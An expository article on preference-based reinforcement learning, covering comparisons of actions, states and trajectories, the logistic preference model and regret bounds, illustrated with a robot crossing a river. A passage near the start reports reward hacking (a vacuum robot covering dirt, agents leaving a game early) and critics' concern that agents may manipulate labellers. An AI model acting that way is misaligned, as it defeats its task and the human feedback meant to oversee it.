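# What people are asked to compare in preference-based reinforcement learning, and why the field has no common framework

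## Reinforcement learning from comparisons and the missing common framework

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, a program or robot that acts in an environment, learns how to behave from judgements of the form "this one is better than that one". These judgements usually come from a person, called the labeller. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent instead receives a number, the reward, after each action and tries to maximise the total. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) reports that two research groups introduced the preference-based setting independently in 2011. The better-known name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later and at first meant the same thing.

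Depending on the method, the labeller may compare two actions in the same situation, two situations, two complete runs of the agent, two short clips from such runs, or two whole ways of behaving.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward for each state and action, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action.

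A robot at a junction, J, has to reach a goal across a river. It can choose the bridge, which leads to state B, or the road, which leads to state R. Either choice gives a reward of −1. From B the robot reaches the goal with probability 0.9 (reward +10) and falls into the river with probability 0.1 (reward −20). From R it goes on to R2 (−1) and then to the goal (+10). Runs end at the goal or in the river, and there is no discounting.

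| Choice at J | Run | Probability | Rewards | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | J, B, goal | 0.9 | −1, +10 | 9 |
| Bridge | J, B, river | 0.1 | −1, −20 | −21 |
| Road | J, R, R2, goal | 1 | −1, −1, +10 | 8 |

A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run, and it is complete if it goes from a start state to the end of the run. The return is the sum of rewards over a complete trajectory. A segment is a short stretch of a trajectory, such as the robot's move from R to R2.

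A policy is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Only J offers the robot a choice, so a policy here is set by one number, the probability p of taking the bridge. The value of a state is the expected return from that state onwards under a given policy. State B has the value 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−20) = 7, and R has the value −1 + 10 = 9. The value of J is 8 − 2p, which is 6 if the robot always takes the bridge and 8 if it always takes the road. Under the optimal policy, the robot therefore always takes the road, even though it crosses the bridge in the best single run in the table.

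Preference methods keep all of this except the reward function. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng introduced this reduced model in 2004 for learning from demonstrations, and Wirth and Fürnkranz adopted it in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2013) under its usual name, MDP\R, a Markov decision process without rewards. For the robot, the map, the moves and the probabilities stay, but the agent sees a set of comparisons instead of the last two columns of the table. Each method needs its own assumption about whether the labeller has anything like those missing numbers in mind.

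### Why comparisons replace rewards

A person has to write the reward function, and small changes in it can produce very different behaviour. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) begins with reward hacking, where the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Its example is a robotic vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera sees no more dirt, and which may therefore cover the dirt up. Reward shaping is a related difficulty. A reward that arrives only on success gives the agent little to learn from, so designers add intermediate rewards, which they then have to balance against the goal. Kaufmann and colleagues cite agents that pursued the intermediate rewards and never achieved the goal, and others that left a game early to avoid negative rewards.

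Some events should never happen. An infinitely negative reward would express this, but it breaks the standard algorithms, so the designer has to pick a finite number. Fürnkranz, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2012), in *Preference-based reinforcement learning*, cite a cancer treatment simulation whose designers set the reward for a patient's death at −60. The designers also had to trade off tumour size against drug toxicity, which took four threshold values and eight scores. They noted that these values strongly influenced the results.

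Fürnkranz and colleagues replaced the scores with a rule for comparing two courses of treatment. A course the patient survives beats one the patient does not. If the patient survives both, one course is at least as good as the other when neither its peak toxicity nor its final tumour size is higher. All other pairs are incomparable, including those in which the patient dies either way. Nobody has to decide how much toxicity a smaller tumour is worth, but the rule yields fewer comparisons to learn from, and there may no longer be a single best policy.

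With comparisons, the designer thus does not have to specify numerical rewards, but the agent may still not do what people want. Kaufmann and colleagues report a continuing debate about this problem, in which critics argue that an agent may learn to exploit errors in the labeller's judgement or manipulate the labeller into giving feedback that is easier to satisfy. Most methods also turn the comparisons back into a reward function before they train the agent.

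### The logistic formula

The usual conversion relies on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If G(τ) is the return of a trajectory τ, and ≻ means "preferred to", the probability that the labeller prefers the first of two trajectories is

P(τ₁ ≻ τ₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(G(τ₂) − G(τ₁))).

The return of the bridge run that reaches the goal (9) exceeds that of the road run (8) by 1, so the labeller should pick the bridge run with probability 0.73. The learning algorithm works backwards from the labeller's choices, searching for the reward function that makes them most probable. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that reward function.

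A formula like this, which gives the probability of a choice once the rewards are fixed, is called a preference model. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) traces the standard version to a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano and colleagues. Most later methods follow that paper closely, adding only ways to use fewer comparisons or train the policy better.

The formula only gives the probability of a choice once the return of each trajectory is known, which is too little to serve as a common framework for the field. Zhang and Ying, in *Sign-SZPO* (2026), call even this formula arguably restrictive, since human preferences need not follow a logistic curve. It also doesn't allow for a labeller who finds two trajectories incomparable. Drago, Mussi and colleagues, in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026), observe that practical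 methods usually discard such pairs, although the refusal to choose may be informative because it can indicate that two goals, such as speed and safety, conflict.

### The complaint of 2013 and 2017

Wirth and Fürnkranz opened their 2013 survey by saying that learning a policy from preferences "is not a clearly defined problem". They found no common definition of preferences and no consensus on what one may assume about the underlying decision process. They partly addressed this by writing every preference as a relation between two sequences of states and actions, so that a preference between actions becomes a comparison of one-step sequences. But they concluded that other aspects, including the definition of optimality, still lacked a unifying framework.

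Four years later Wirth and colleagues repeated the complaint in a much longer survey, which also proposes a formal framework. They wrote that the field "still lacks a coherent framework" and that most publications did not explicitly state the assumptions that matter for applying their algorithms. In 2017 practically all the algorithms made two substantial assumptions, that the labeller can rank any two trajectories and that both trajectories start in the same state. A reader who wants to apply such a method elsewhere has to work out unstated assumptions like these from the algorithm itself.

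The field lacks a common framework partly because of how it began. One of the two founding groups, around Riad Akrour, asked an expert to judge the behaviour of competing policies and learned to rank the policies. The other, around Weiwei Cheng, learned to rank the actions available in each state. Fürnkranz and colleagues, whose article extends the second approach, started from preferences between trajectories and derived preferences between policies, actions and states from them. They left open how these relations depend on one another, but called an answer "a key prerequisite" for preference-based counterparts to the standard algorithms of reinforcement learning.

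Experiments could not settle which approach was better. The 2017 survey describes a few applications to robots and chess, but otherwise researchers mostly tested their methods on toy problems, with comparisons computed from a known return. They usually altered the problems, for instance by adding noise or removing the conditions that end a run. Wirth and colleagues concluded that the algorithms could not be compared satisfactorily.

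Work on the foundations has continued since. In *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Sequential Decision Making with Preference Feedback*, Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2025) still set out to build a theoretical basis linking preferences to rewards, and the 2026 paper on incomparable trajectories defines yet another kind of decision process.

### Three questions for a framework

A framework for learning from comparisons has to specify which two things the labeller sees, what the judgement implies about them, and how to combine many such judgements into a ranking of policies.

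Studies differ in which two things they show people, and the literature's vocabulary hides some of the differences. For Kaufmann and colleagues, a trajectory runs to the end of the task, and anything shorter is a segment. Wirth and Fürnkranz use "trajectory" for both and add "complete" when they need to specify a full one. The 2017 survey covers preferences between actions, states and trajectories, and lists the method of Christiano and colleagues under trajectories, although that method compares segments. The distinction matters because a judgement about two complete trajectories does not carry over to their parts. As Wirth and Fürnkranz point out, nobody knows how the steps outside those parts contributed to the judgement.

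Researchers disagree about what people judge when they compare two clips. Suppose one clip shows the robot moving from J onto the bridge and the other shows it moving from J onto the road. Each move earns −1, so a labeller who adds up the rewards in each clip has no preference, but one who thinks ahead to the river prefers the road. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work assumes that people judge a clip by the rewards inside it, while a rival account holds that they judge how good the actions were by the standard of optimal behaviour. *SP3O* itself assumes that people anticipate what the policy under evaluation would do next.

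Even an answer of "neither" is ambiguous. Wirth and Fürnkranz distinguish indifference, where each sequence is at least as good as the other, from incomparability, where neither is at least as good as the other. In the 2017 survey's notation, two options are indifferent whenever neither is strictly preferred, so incomparability has no symbol of its own.

Wirth and Fürnkranz call deriving a ranking of policies from judgements "the key step". A labeller judges particular runs, but a policy can produce many runs, each with its own probability. As Fürnkranz and colleagues explain, ordinary reinforcement learning simplifies this by reducing each run to a number, the return, and then averaging the returns, weighted by probability. Always taking the bridge thus scores 6, and always taking the road scores 8.

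Without the numbers there is no average, so policies have to be compared by some other rule. Wirth and Fürnkranz list several. Under the strictest, one policy is better than another only if every run it can produce is better than every run of the other. Neither route wins by that rule, since a bridge run may be better or worse than the road run. Under a weaker rule, the better policy is the one whose runs win more often. If the labeller always picks the run with the higher return, the bridge wins nine times out of ten. This rule therefore ranks the bridge first, while expected return ranks the road first, even though the labeller's answers are the same in each case.

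### What people compare and what the algorithm learns

An algorithm need not learn the same kind of object that the labeller compares. Wirth and colleagues distinguish three things it may learn from comparisons.

A preference-based algorithm may learn a policy directly, as Aaron Wilson and colleagues' did in 2012. Their labeller compared short trajectories, and the algorithm estimated the probability that each candidate policy was the one the labeller wanted.

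The algorithm may instead learn to predict the labeller's preferences. Fürnkranz and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each pair of actions to predict which is better in a given state, then combined the classifiers' votes to rank the actions. Wirth and colleagues call such a predictor a preference model too, so the term covers both a predictor that the algorithm learns and a formula that the researcher assumes, such as the logistic one.

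It may instead learn a utility function, which assigns numbers to trajectories or single steps and serves in place of the missing reward. Akrour's group learned one from comparisons of trajectories, and Matt Zucker and colleagues from comparisons of states.

For the robot, the first kind of method would produce the instruction "take the road at J", the second would predict that the labeller prefers the road to the bridge at J, and the third would assign a number to every move on the map. The numbers are the most versatile output because the algorithm can use them to score runs that nobody has judged, and numbers for single steps may remain useful if the map changes.

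These combinations have also made the name of the field ambiguous. Kaufmann and colleagues note that some authors reserve "preference-based reinforcement learning" for methods that learn a policy directly, while others, including Christiano and Wirth, also use it for methods that learn a reward first. The learned reward need not match the labeller's own; Wirth and colleagues require only that it lead to the same optimal policy.

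## Comparing actions in a state, and comparing states

The smallest question a labeller can answer is which of two actions is better in a given state. At the junction J, for example, the labeller may prefer to take the road rather than the bridge. The usual notation, a ≻ₛ a′, means that the labeller prefers action a to action a′ in state s, and the judgement applies only to that state.

### Three readings of "better"

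A labeller who prefers one action to another may mean that it earns more immediate reward. In that case the two moves at J tie, since each earns −1. The labeller may instead mean that the action leads to a higher return if the robot acts optimally afterwards. The road then scores −1 + 9 = 8 and the bridge scores −1 + 7 = 6. Or the labeller may mean that the action leads to a higher return if the robot then follows a particular policy the labeller has in mind, which may or may not be optimal.

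The two long-term readings give the same answer at J, because the robot has no choices left once it leaves the junction. They can give different answers one step earlier. Suppose the robot starts at a dock, D, where it can drive to J (−1) or board a ferry (−4) that takes it straight to the goal (+10).

| Reading | Drive to J | Ferry | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate reward | −1 | −4 | Drive |
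| Optimal behaviour afterwards | −1 + 8 = 7 | −4 + 10 = 6 | Drive |
| Always taking the bridge at J | −1 + 6 = 5 | −4 + 10 = 6 | Ferry |

A labeller who answers "ferry" is right about a robot that always takes the bridge and wrong about one that takes the road.

Immediate comparisons are the easiest kind to make, but they are also the hardest to use. A robot that plans ahead must sometimes weigh a loss in one state against a later gain in another, and comparisons within a state don't show how large either one is. Suppose the move from R to R2 had a reward of −6 instead of −1. R offers only one action, so no comparison within any state changes, and the two moves at J still tie. But the road is now worth 3, and the robot should take the bridge. Even if a labeller compared the immediate rewards of every pair of actions in every state, the answers would not show which of the two maps is the real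 one. Wirth and colleagues make the same point in general terms, and cite two studies of robots that learn from human advice, in which feedback about immediate rewards was also difficult to use.

Long-term comparisons remove this problem. If the labeller has identified the best action in a state, the robot only has to take it, and the algorithm only has to generalise to states without comparisons. But this leaves the hard part to the labeller. To judge an action by what optimal behaviour would achieve afterwards, the labeller has to know how best to do the task from that point on, which is close to having solved it.

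Judging by a stated policy is easier for the labeller, who can watch what that policy does. But these judgements can become outdated as the policy changes. Once the robot learns to take the road at J, the ferry is no longer the better choice at D.

### Preference-based policy iteration

Cheng's group built its 2011 algorithm on the stated-policy reading, and Fürnkranz and colleagues developed it further in 2012. They started from approximate policy iteration, a method that Michail Lagoudakis and Ronald Parr had published in 2003, and replaced its search for the single best action with comparisons between pairs. The algorithm begins with a random policy and repeats five steps:

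1. Draw a sample of states.
2. In each of these states, try every action in a simulator and follow the current policy afterwards. Researchers call such a simulated run a roll-out. Repeat it several times for each action.
3. Compare the roll-outs for each pair of actions, and record a preference if one action does clearly better.
4. Train a label ranker, a program that puts a set of labels in order for a given input. Here the labels are the actions and the input is the state.
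5. Adopt the policy of taking the top-ranked action in each state, and start again with that policy.

The cycle ends when the policy stops changing or after a fixed number of rounds.

The comparisons are repeated because earlier judgements can go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose the robot starts with a policy that always takes the bridge. The first round favours the road at J but the ferry at D, because roll-outs that drive from D to J still take the bridge. In the second round, the roll-outs from D follow the new policy and take the road at J, so driving to J is preferred to the ferry.

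The label ranker needs a classifier for each pair of actions, so k actions require k(k − 1)/2 classifiers. That is 3 classifiers for three actions and 136 for seventeen. The method therefore does not suit tasks with very many actions.

Step 3 can work with or without numbers. If the simulator reports rewards, the algorithm can average the returns and apply a t-test. If it reports only which of two roll-outs is better, the algorithm counts wins and applies a sign test, which checks whether the count is too lopsided to be chance. (Counting wins can favour an action with a lower expected return, as it would with the bridge at J.)

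Fürnkranz and colleagues first tried the algorithm on two standard control problems with known rewards, so the comparisons came from computed returns, not from people. In one problem, a cart must keep a pole upright for more than 1,000 time steps. In the other, a car must build up momentum to get out of a steep valley in fewer than 75 steps. They divided the available range of force into 3, 5, 9 or 17 actions, added noise, and ran each problem 750 times with different settings.

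With more actions to choose from, neighbouring actions become almost identical and there is rarely a clear best action. Lagoudakis and Parr's method learns nothing from a state unless one action is significantly better than all the others. The preference-based version can learn from a state if at least two actions differ significantly, even if both are poor.

| Problem | Actions | Usable states, original method | Usable states, preference-based | Possible comparisons obtained, original | Possible comparisons obtained, preference-based |
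|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole | 3 | 59% | 74% | 39% | 63% |
| Pole | 5 | 40% | 76% | 16% | 58% |
| Pole | 9 | 27% | 78% | 6% | 54% |
| Car | 3 | 32% | 45% | 21% | 35% |
| Car | 5 | 23% | 51% | 9% | 31% |
| Car | 9 | 15% | 54% | 3% | 28% |

As the number of actions grew, the original method produced a good policy less often, while the success rate of the preference-based version stayed about the same. A hybrid that trained a label ranker only on comparisons involving a clear winner declined like the original, so the improvement came from the extra comparisons and not from the ranker.

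A variation compares only two randomly chosen actions in each state. It worked about as well for the same number of comparisons, but it needed more simulation. With five actions, trying all five in two states yields up to 20 comparisons, while the same number of roll-outs spent trying two actions in each of five states yields at most 5. The variation therefore makes sense when simulations are easy to run and a person's answers are hard to get.

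The cancer treatment simulation was a harder test, because the rule for comparing treatments leaves many pairs incomparable and gives no number to average. Fürnkranz and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients over six months, with a choice of four doses each month. For each pair of doses, they compared ten pairs of roll-outs and recorded a preference if a sign test was significant at the 0.1 level. They then tested the learned policy on 200 new simulated patients, comparing it with four constant doses and a random choice of dose. No random mixture of the constant doses matched the learned policy on both tumour size and toxicity, though at least one mixture beat choosing the dose at random. The learned policy also had the lowest death rate.

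These results show that an algorithm can learn from action comparisons alone, but the conditions were favorable. The simulator had to start from any chosen state, and it never misjudged a roll-out as a person might. The algorithm also has to simulate long runs from every sampled state because it cannot pass information between states. Ordinary reinforcement learning does this with the Bellman equation, which computes the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. If the robot knows that R is worth 9, it can work out that J is worth 8 and that driving from D is worth 7, but if it knows only that the road beats the bridge at J, it can conclude nothing about D. Fürnkranz and colleagues called a preference-based equivalent of the equation "the key missing link" to a version of Q-learning, a standard algorithm that learns the values of actions from experience. They also left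 open under what conditions action comparisons are enough to reconstruct the best overall policy.

### Comparing states

A labeller can also compare two states, such as being at B, on the bridge, and being at R, on the road. R is better in the long run, since it is worth 9 and B only 7. But B's 7 comes entirely from the next move, while the next move from R earns −1, so a labeller who thinks only of the next reward prefers B. The two readings give opposite answers here, whereas comparing actions at J only produced a tie in one case.

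Wirth and colleagues consider comparisons of states, which relate different parts of the map, more informative than comparisons of actions. On the long-term reading, preferring R to B means judging that some action in R is better than every action in B. State comparisons are also slightly easier for the labeller, who still has to judge what will happen next but does not have to weigh individual actions.

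Immediate state comparisons raise a new form of the adding-up problem. If one state is preferred to all others and a second is preferred to all but a few, the comparisons do not show whether one visit to the best state is worth more than several visits to the second.

Zucker, Bagnell and colleagues (2010), in *An Optimization Approach to Rough Terrain Locomotion*, programmed LittleDog, a four-legged robot, to cross rough ground. Their planner added up the costs of the states along a route, so it needed a cost for each state. Engineers usually tune such costs by hand, but Zucker's group learned them from comparisons of states, using a technique that Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray (2024), in *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, identify as support vector ranking. It scores each state as a weighted sum of measurable features and searches for weights that put the preferred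 state ahead by a fixed margin. If d is the preferred state's score minus the other's, the penalty for a comparison is max(0, 1 − d), which is zero once d reaches 1.

The labeller's answers determine only the order of the states. The choice between a long route over good ground and a short one over bad ground depends on the size of the costs, which comes from the features and the margin. However, the labeller could correct the result. According to Wirth and colleagues, the planner produced new routes from the learned scores, and the labeller could pick any state along them and add more comparisons.

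Zucker and colleagues report that learning the costs substantially reduced the hand-tuning, and that LittleDog crossed a variety of rough terrain. The robot also relied on a hierarchy of planners, constant replanning and reflexes, so its success is only indirect evidence that the comparisons helped.

### From a ranking of states to a policy

To choose an action at state J based on a preference for state R over state B, the robot also needs the transition probabilities, which show that the road leads to R and the bridge to B. An action comparison does not require them, because the labeller has already named the better action.

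If every action has a certain outcome, the robot can take the action that leads to the highest-ranked state. If outcomes depend on chance, the ranking is not enough to choose an action. Suppose the road leads to a flooded stretch, F, instead of R one time in ten, and the labeller ranks R above B and B above F. If F is worth 0, the road has an expected value of 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, which is higher than the bridge's 7. If F is worth −20, the road's expected value drops to 6.1 and the bridge is better, even though the ranking is the same.

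Algorithms therefore fit a number U to each state and choose the action with the highest expected U in the next state:

π(s) = the action a that maximises Σ P(s′ | s, a) U(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

Wirth and colleagues note that an agent can compute this sum exactly only if it knows the transition probabilities and the states are discrete. They add that numbers learned from long-term comparisons depend on the optimal policy for a particular task, so they are hard to transfer to another task.

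### Annotated chess games

In chess, the rules determine the transitions, and comparisons can be drawn from commentators' existing annotations. Commentators mark moves with one of six symbols, from "??" for a very poor move to "!!" for a very good one. They mark positions on a seven-step scale, from a decisive advantage for White to a decisive advantage for Black, with a separate symbol for "unclear". Two alternative moves in the same position give an action comparison if their marks differ, and two positions with different marks give a state comparison.

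Fürnkranz and colleagues warn that marks for moves and marks for positions are not interchangeable. A brilliant move that is the only way to avoid immediate defeat may still leave the player in a bad position, and a poor move that misses a checkmate may still leave the player in a good one.

In *First Steps Towards Learning from Game Annotations* (2012), Wirth and Fürnkranz started from commentators' marks on moves. From 86,767 annotated games they extracted 190,143 usable comparisons, of which fewer than 0.2% contradicted one another. Since a move determines the next position, they could turn each comparison of two moves into a comparison of the two resulting positions. But the commentators had judged moves by their long-term consequences, and the position immediately after a move is often misleading. In the middle of an exchange, for instance, one player is briefly a piece behind. To reconstruct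 the long-term consequences, the researchers followed the commentator's suggested continuation and then searched ahead for a quiet position.

They used support vector ranking to learn new weights for the 16 features that Cuckoo, an open-source chess program, uses to evaluate positions. The learned weights predicted 65.1% of the commentators' preferences, compared with 66.2% for the original weights and 68.7% for a neural network, which was harder to build into the program. In play, the versions with learned weights were clearly stronger than one with random weights (Elo 2332) but much weaker than the original (Elo 2966).

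*Preference Learning from Annotated Game Databases* (Wirth and Fürnkranz, 2014) added the marks on positions, which gave 5.05 million comparisons of positions from the same games. It compared positions only within a single game, because one commentator's "decisive advantage" may be another's "moderate advantage". Weights learned from positions produced much better play than weights learned from moves, and adding the moves to the positions did not help. There were over 25 times as many comparisons of positions as of moves, so the test does not show that a single comparison of positions is worth more than one of moves. But a tenth of the position data was already almost as good as all of it, so quantity was probably not the main limitation.

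The learned weights undervalued material, the total worth of a player's pieces. Wirth and Fürnkranz suspected that commentators mark only positions they find interesting and don't note obvious ones, such as when a player has lost a queen for nothing, so the program had little chance to learn that these positions are losing. To test this, they took positions marked as decisive, removed another piece from the losing side, and added the artificial rule that the new position was even worse. Weights learned with these additions beat all the other learned weights. Performance levelled off with a quarter of the games, which supplied about 2.1 million comparisons. It remained below that of the hand-tuned program.

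The commentators were mostly expert players working without time pressure, and the program encoded the rules exactly. Even so, the 16 weights learned from millions of judgements were worse than those the program's author had set. The artificial positions helped because they covered kinds of states that people had not chosen to judge.

### State-wise comparisons since 2025

By 2017, trajectory comparisons had become the most common kind, mainly because they require less foresight from the labeller. Recent work has returned to comparing actions within a state for two reasons.

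Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that such comparisons can be easier to collect, since a labeller may need only a single frame of a video game and not a whole video. Their algorithm learns no reward function. It uses the policy's own probabilities to predict the labeller's choice between actions a and b:

P(a ≻ b | s) = π(a | s)^α / (π(a | s)^α + π(b | s)^α).

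The algorithm adjusts the policy to make the labeller's choices as probable as possible. The constant α controls how strongly the policy must favour an action to account for a given pattern of choices. Methods for training language models use similar formulas, treating a whole response as a single action.

Khorasani and colleagues prove that this procedure recovers the optimal policy, assuming that the labeller judges each action by the return it leads to if the agent behaves optimally afterwards, and follows the logistic formula with a steepness β. Their definition of "optimal" includes a bonus for keeping the policy somewhat random, so that the agent continues to explore. If Q\*(s, a) is the resulting long-term value of action a in state s, the best-fitting policy chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp((β/α) Q\*(s, a)). At J, where the values are 8 and 6, a labeller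 with β = 1 prefers the road 88% of the time. The learned policy takes the road with probability 0.88 if α is 1 and 0.98 if α is 0.5.

The proof thus relies on the most demanding reading, in which the labeller knows how best to continue the task, and the experiments did not test whether people know this. On six simulated control tasks, the researchers generated the comparisons from action values that the agent had learned from numerical rewards. The algorithm matched or beat soft actor-critic, a strong reward-based method, on the four walking and swimming tasks the researchers single out, and its progress was smoother. In their test without numerical rewards for the agent, simulated labellers compared complete trajectories in a small grid world. The researchers list tests with real people as future work.

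In *From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs*, Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2026) return to comparing options within a state, this time because the comparison itself may change what happens next. In their example, a website shows a user two items and observes which one the user clicks, which influences what the user wants to see afterwards. At every state the learner chooses a pair of options, sees which one wins, and moves to a next state that may depend on the pair.

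They assume very little about the preferences. A user may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and the preferences may change arbitrarily from one run to the next. No fixed reward function could produce such choices. Instead of a reward, each option gets a Borda score, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from all the options, itself included. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. Counting a comparison with itself as 50%, A scores (0.5 + 0.9 + 0.4)/3 = 0.6, C scores 0.5 and B scores 0.4, so A ranks first even though C usually beats it.

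The learner tries to keep its total loss over the run low, and its loss at each step depends on the Borda scores of the two options it shows. This is an immediate reading of the comparisons, and it avoids the adding-up problem by assuming that a Borda score of 0.6 in one state counts for as much as 0.6 in any other, even if the user cares far more about one of the choices. The assumption is plausible for clicks on a website. For the robot, it would mean treating a slight preference about scenery like a strong preference about falling into a river, if the labeller was equally consistent about both.

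In return Tsuchiya and colleagues can say how quickly learning is possible. They measure the learner's total shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight. With H steps per run, S states, K options and T runs, and with known transitions, the shortfall in the worst case grows in proportion to

(H³SK)^(1/3) · T^(2/3),

apart from logarithmic factors and an upper limit of HT. They prove that their algorithm achieves this rate and that no algorithm can improve on it by more than those factors. The average shortfall per run therefore halves when the number of runs increases eightfold. Unknown transitions add only terms that matter less as T grows.

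To estimate the scores, the algorithm occasionally shows a random pair of options in each state it visits. Some of these options may be poor, and showing them may lead the user into worse states for the rest of the run. If the pair did not affect the next state, the shortfall would be smaller by a factor of H^(1/3), where H is the number of steps in a run. For a run of 27 steps, that factor is 3.

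Unlike comparing whole sequences, this approach provides an answer at every step, so the algorithm does not have to work out which step the labeller liked or disliked. It also tolerates cyclic or unstable preferences. Tsuchiya and colleagues do not present it as a replacement for sequence comparisons, since neither kind of feedback reduces directly to the other. They leave sequence comparisons with arbitrarily changing preferences for future work.

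## Comparing complete trajectories and short segments

A labeller can also watch two complete runs, from start state to end, and choose the better one. This takes less foresight than comparing actions or states, because the labeller has seen how each run turned out. According to Wirth and colleagues, the labeller can judge a run by its overall behaviour, such as whether it moves towards the goal jerkily or in a straight line, or by whether it passes through states the labeller knows to be good.

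The algorithm has a harder task, because it receives a single answer about a sequence that may contain hundreds of actions. *Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Wirth, 2017) says that preferences are difficult to use for sequential decisions because nobody knows which decisions caused them. Researchers call this problem credit assignment. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a similar problem when a reward arrives only at the end of a run, but there the agent at least receives a number, while a comparison shows only which of two runs was better.

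### Fitting a utility to each step

The usual solution is to assume that the labeller's opinion of a run is the sum of separate opinions about its steps:

U(τ) = Σ U(sₜ, aₜ), summed over the steps t of the run.

Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, state this additive model in its simplest form. They describe a run by a list of counts, x, which records how often the run visits each pair of state and action. If r is the list of unknown utilities, one for each pair, then U(τ) = r · x. The labeller's answer depends only on the difference between two such sums:

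P(τ₂ ≻ τ₁) = ½ + g(r · (x₂ − x₁)).

Here g is a function that never decreases, lies between −½ and ½, and satisfies g(−z) = −g(z). One choice of g gives the logistic formula, and another describes a labeller who never makes a mistake.

In the junction example, the robot's move from B can end at the goal or in the river, so each utility belongs to a move from one place to the next.

| Run | J→B | B→goal | B→river | J→R | R→R2 | R2→goal |
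|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, reaches goal | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bridge, falls in | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the labeller prefers the successful bridge run to the road run, and the road run to the one that ends in the river. The algorithm then proceeds as follows:

1. It writes each answer as an inequality. The first is U(J→B) + U(B→goal) > U(J→R) + U(R→R2) + U(R2→goal). The second says that the road's sum is greater than U(J→B) + U(B→river).
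2. It considers the inequalities together. The move from J to B appears in both bridge runs and cancels, which leaves U(B→goal) > U(B→river). The two bridge runs therefore differ in worth because of how they ended, and not because of the choice at J.
3. It searches for the utilities that make all the labeller's answers most probable.
4. It passes these utilities to an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, which looks for the policy with the highest expected sum.

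The last three columns of the table are identical because the robot always makes the three moves on the road together. The comparisons therefore constrain only the sum of the three rewards. The algorithm may split a total of 8 into −1, −1 and 10, as in the true rewards, or into 8, 0 and 0. The split doesn't matter on the present map, but it would if someone built a new turning at R2, because the robot's choice there would depend on the reward for the last move alone.

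Methods differ in the third step. Some use the hinge penalty that Zucker's group used for LittleDog, while others use curves that flatten out, so that widening an already large gap between two runs gains little. Novoseller and colleagues keep a probability distribution over all possible lists of utilities, so estimates for rarely seen moves remain uncertain. In each round, their algorithm draws two lists of utilities and two sets of transition probabilities from its current distributions, computes the best policy for each, runs both policies, and asks the labeller to compare the runs.

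Other methods avoid crediting individual steps. Akrour's group clustered similar states and scored a run by the share of its states in each cluster. Wirth and Fürnkranz credited only the choices made in states that both runs visit, and later assumed that every step contributes equally to the return. That assumption reduces the number of comparisons needed, but it fits many tasks badly, including the robot's, where nearly all the reward comes on the last move.

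In all the methods covered by Wirth and colleagues' 2017 survey that add up utilities across steps, future steps count as much as present ones. They explain that the labeller should not have to think about discounting.

### Where the additive model breaks down

The model gives a move the same utility whenever it occurs. This fails if the labeller knows something that the state does not record. Suppose the robot should collect a parcel at the dock and deliver it to the goal, but the state records only the robot's location. The move from R2 to the goal is worth a great deal with the parcel on board and nothing without it, so no single utility fits both cases. Adding "parcel on board" to the state solves the problem, but the designer has to realise that it is needed.

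The order of events causes the same difficulty. Suppose one robot drives twice round the block on its left and then twice round the block on its right, while another alternates between the two blocks. Both make the same moves equally often, so the additive model must give both runs the same utility, even if the labeller dislikes changes of direction. The model therefore cannot account for jerkiness, which a labeller can easily see, unless the state includes the robot's recent motion.

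Credit assignment also becomes harder when two runs start in different states. Suppose one run starts at J and crosses the bridge successfully, for a return of 9, while another starts at the dock, drives to J and takes the road, for a return of 7. A labeller who adds up rewards prefers the run from J, and the model can attribute this preference to the other run's extra move from the dock. But a labeller who allows for the starting point may prefer the run from the dock, because that robot made the better choice at J. If the other utilities are correct, the model can fit this answer only by giving the move from the dock to J a utility above 1, although its true reward is −1. In 2017 Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle different start states.

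Finally, a single utility requires that the labeller can rank any two runs. Suppose run A takes five minutes and leaves the robot undamaged, run B takes three minutes but scratches it, and run C takes six minutes and leaves it undamaged. The labeller may be unable to choose between A and B, or between B and C, and still prefer A to C. If the algorithm records "can't choose" as equal utility, then A and C must also have equal utility, which contradicts the labeller's preference for A over C. Drago and colleagues let the labeller give four kinds of answer. They prove that the fitting problem is then non-convex under every model that meets their requirements, so an algorithm may settle on utilities that are only locally optimal.

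### Guarantees for trajectory comparisons

A regret bound is a limit on a learner's total shortfall against the best policy over T rounds. Novoseller and colleagues proved the first one for preference-based reinforcement learning. They showed that the average shortfall per round approaches zero as T grows, assuming that utilities are additive and the function g is linear. The result is asymptotic, so it gives no guarantee for any particular number of rounds.

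*Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2021) gives a bound that holds for a finite number of rounds and does not require the utility to be a sum over steps. Each run τ is described by d features, φ(τ), which may depend on the whole history. For instance, one feature could count changes of direction. The labeller answers according to the logistic formula, with the weighted sum w · φ(τ) in place of the return, where the weights w are unknown.

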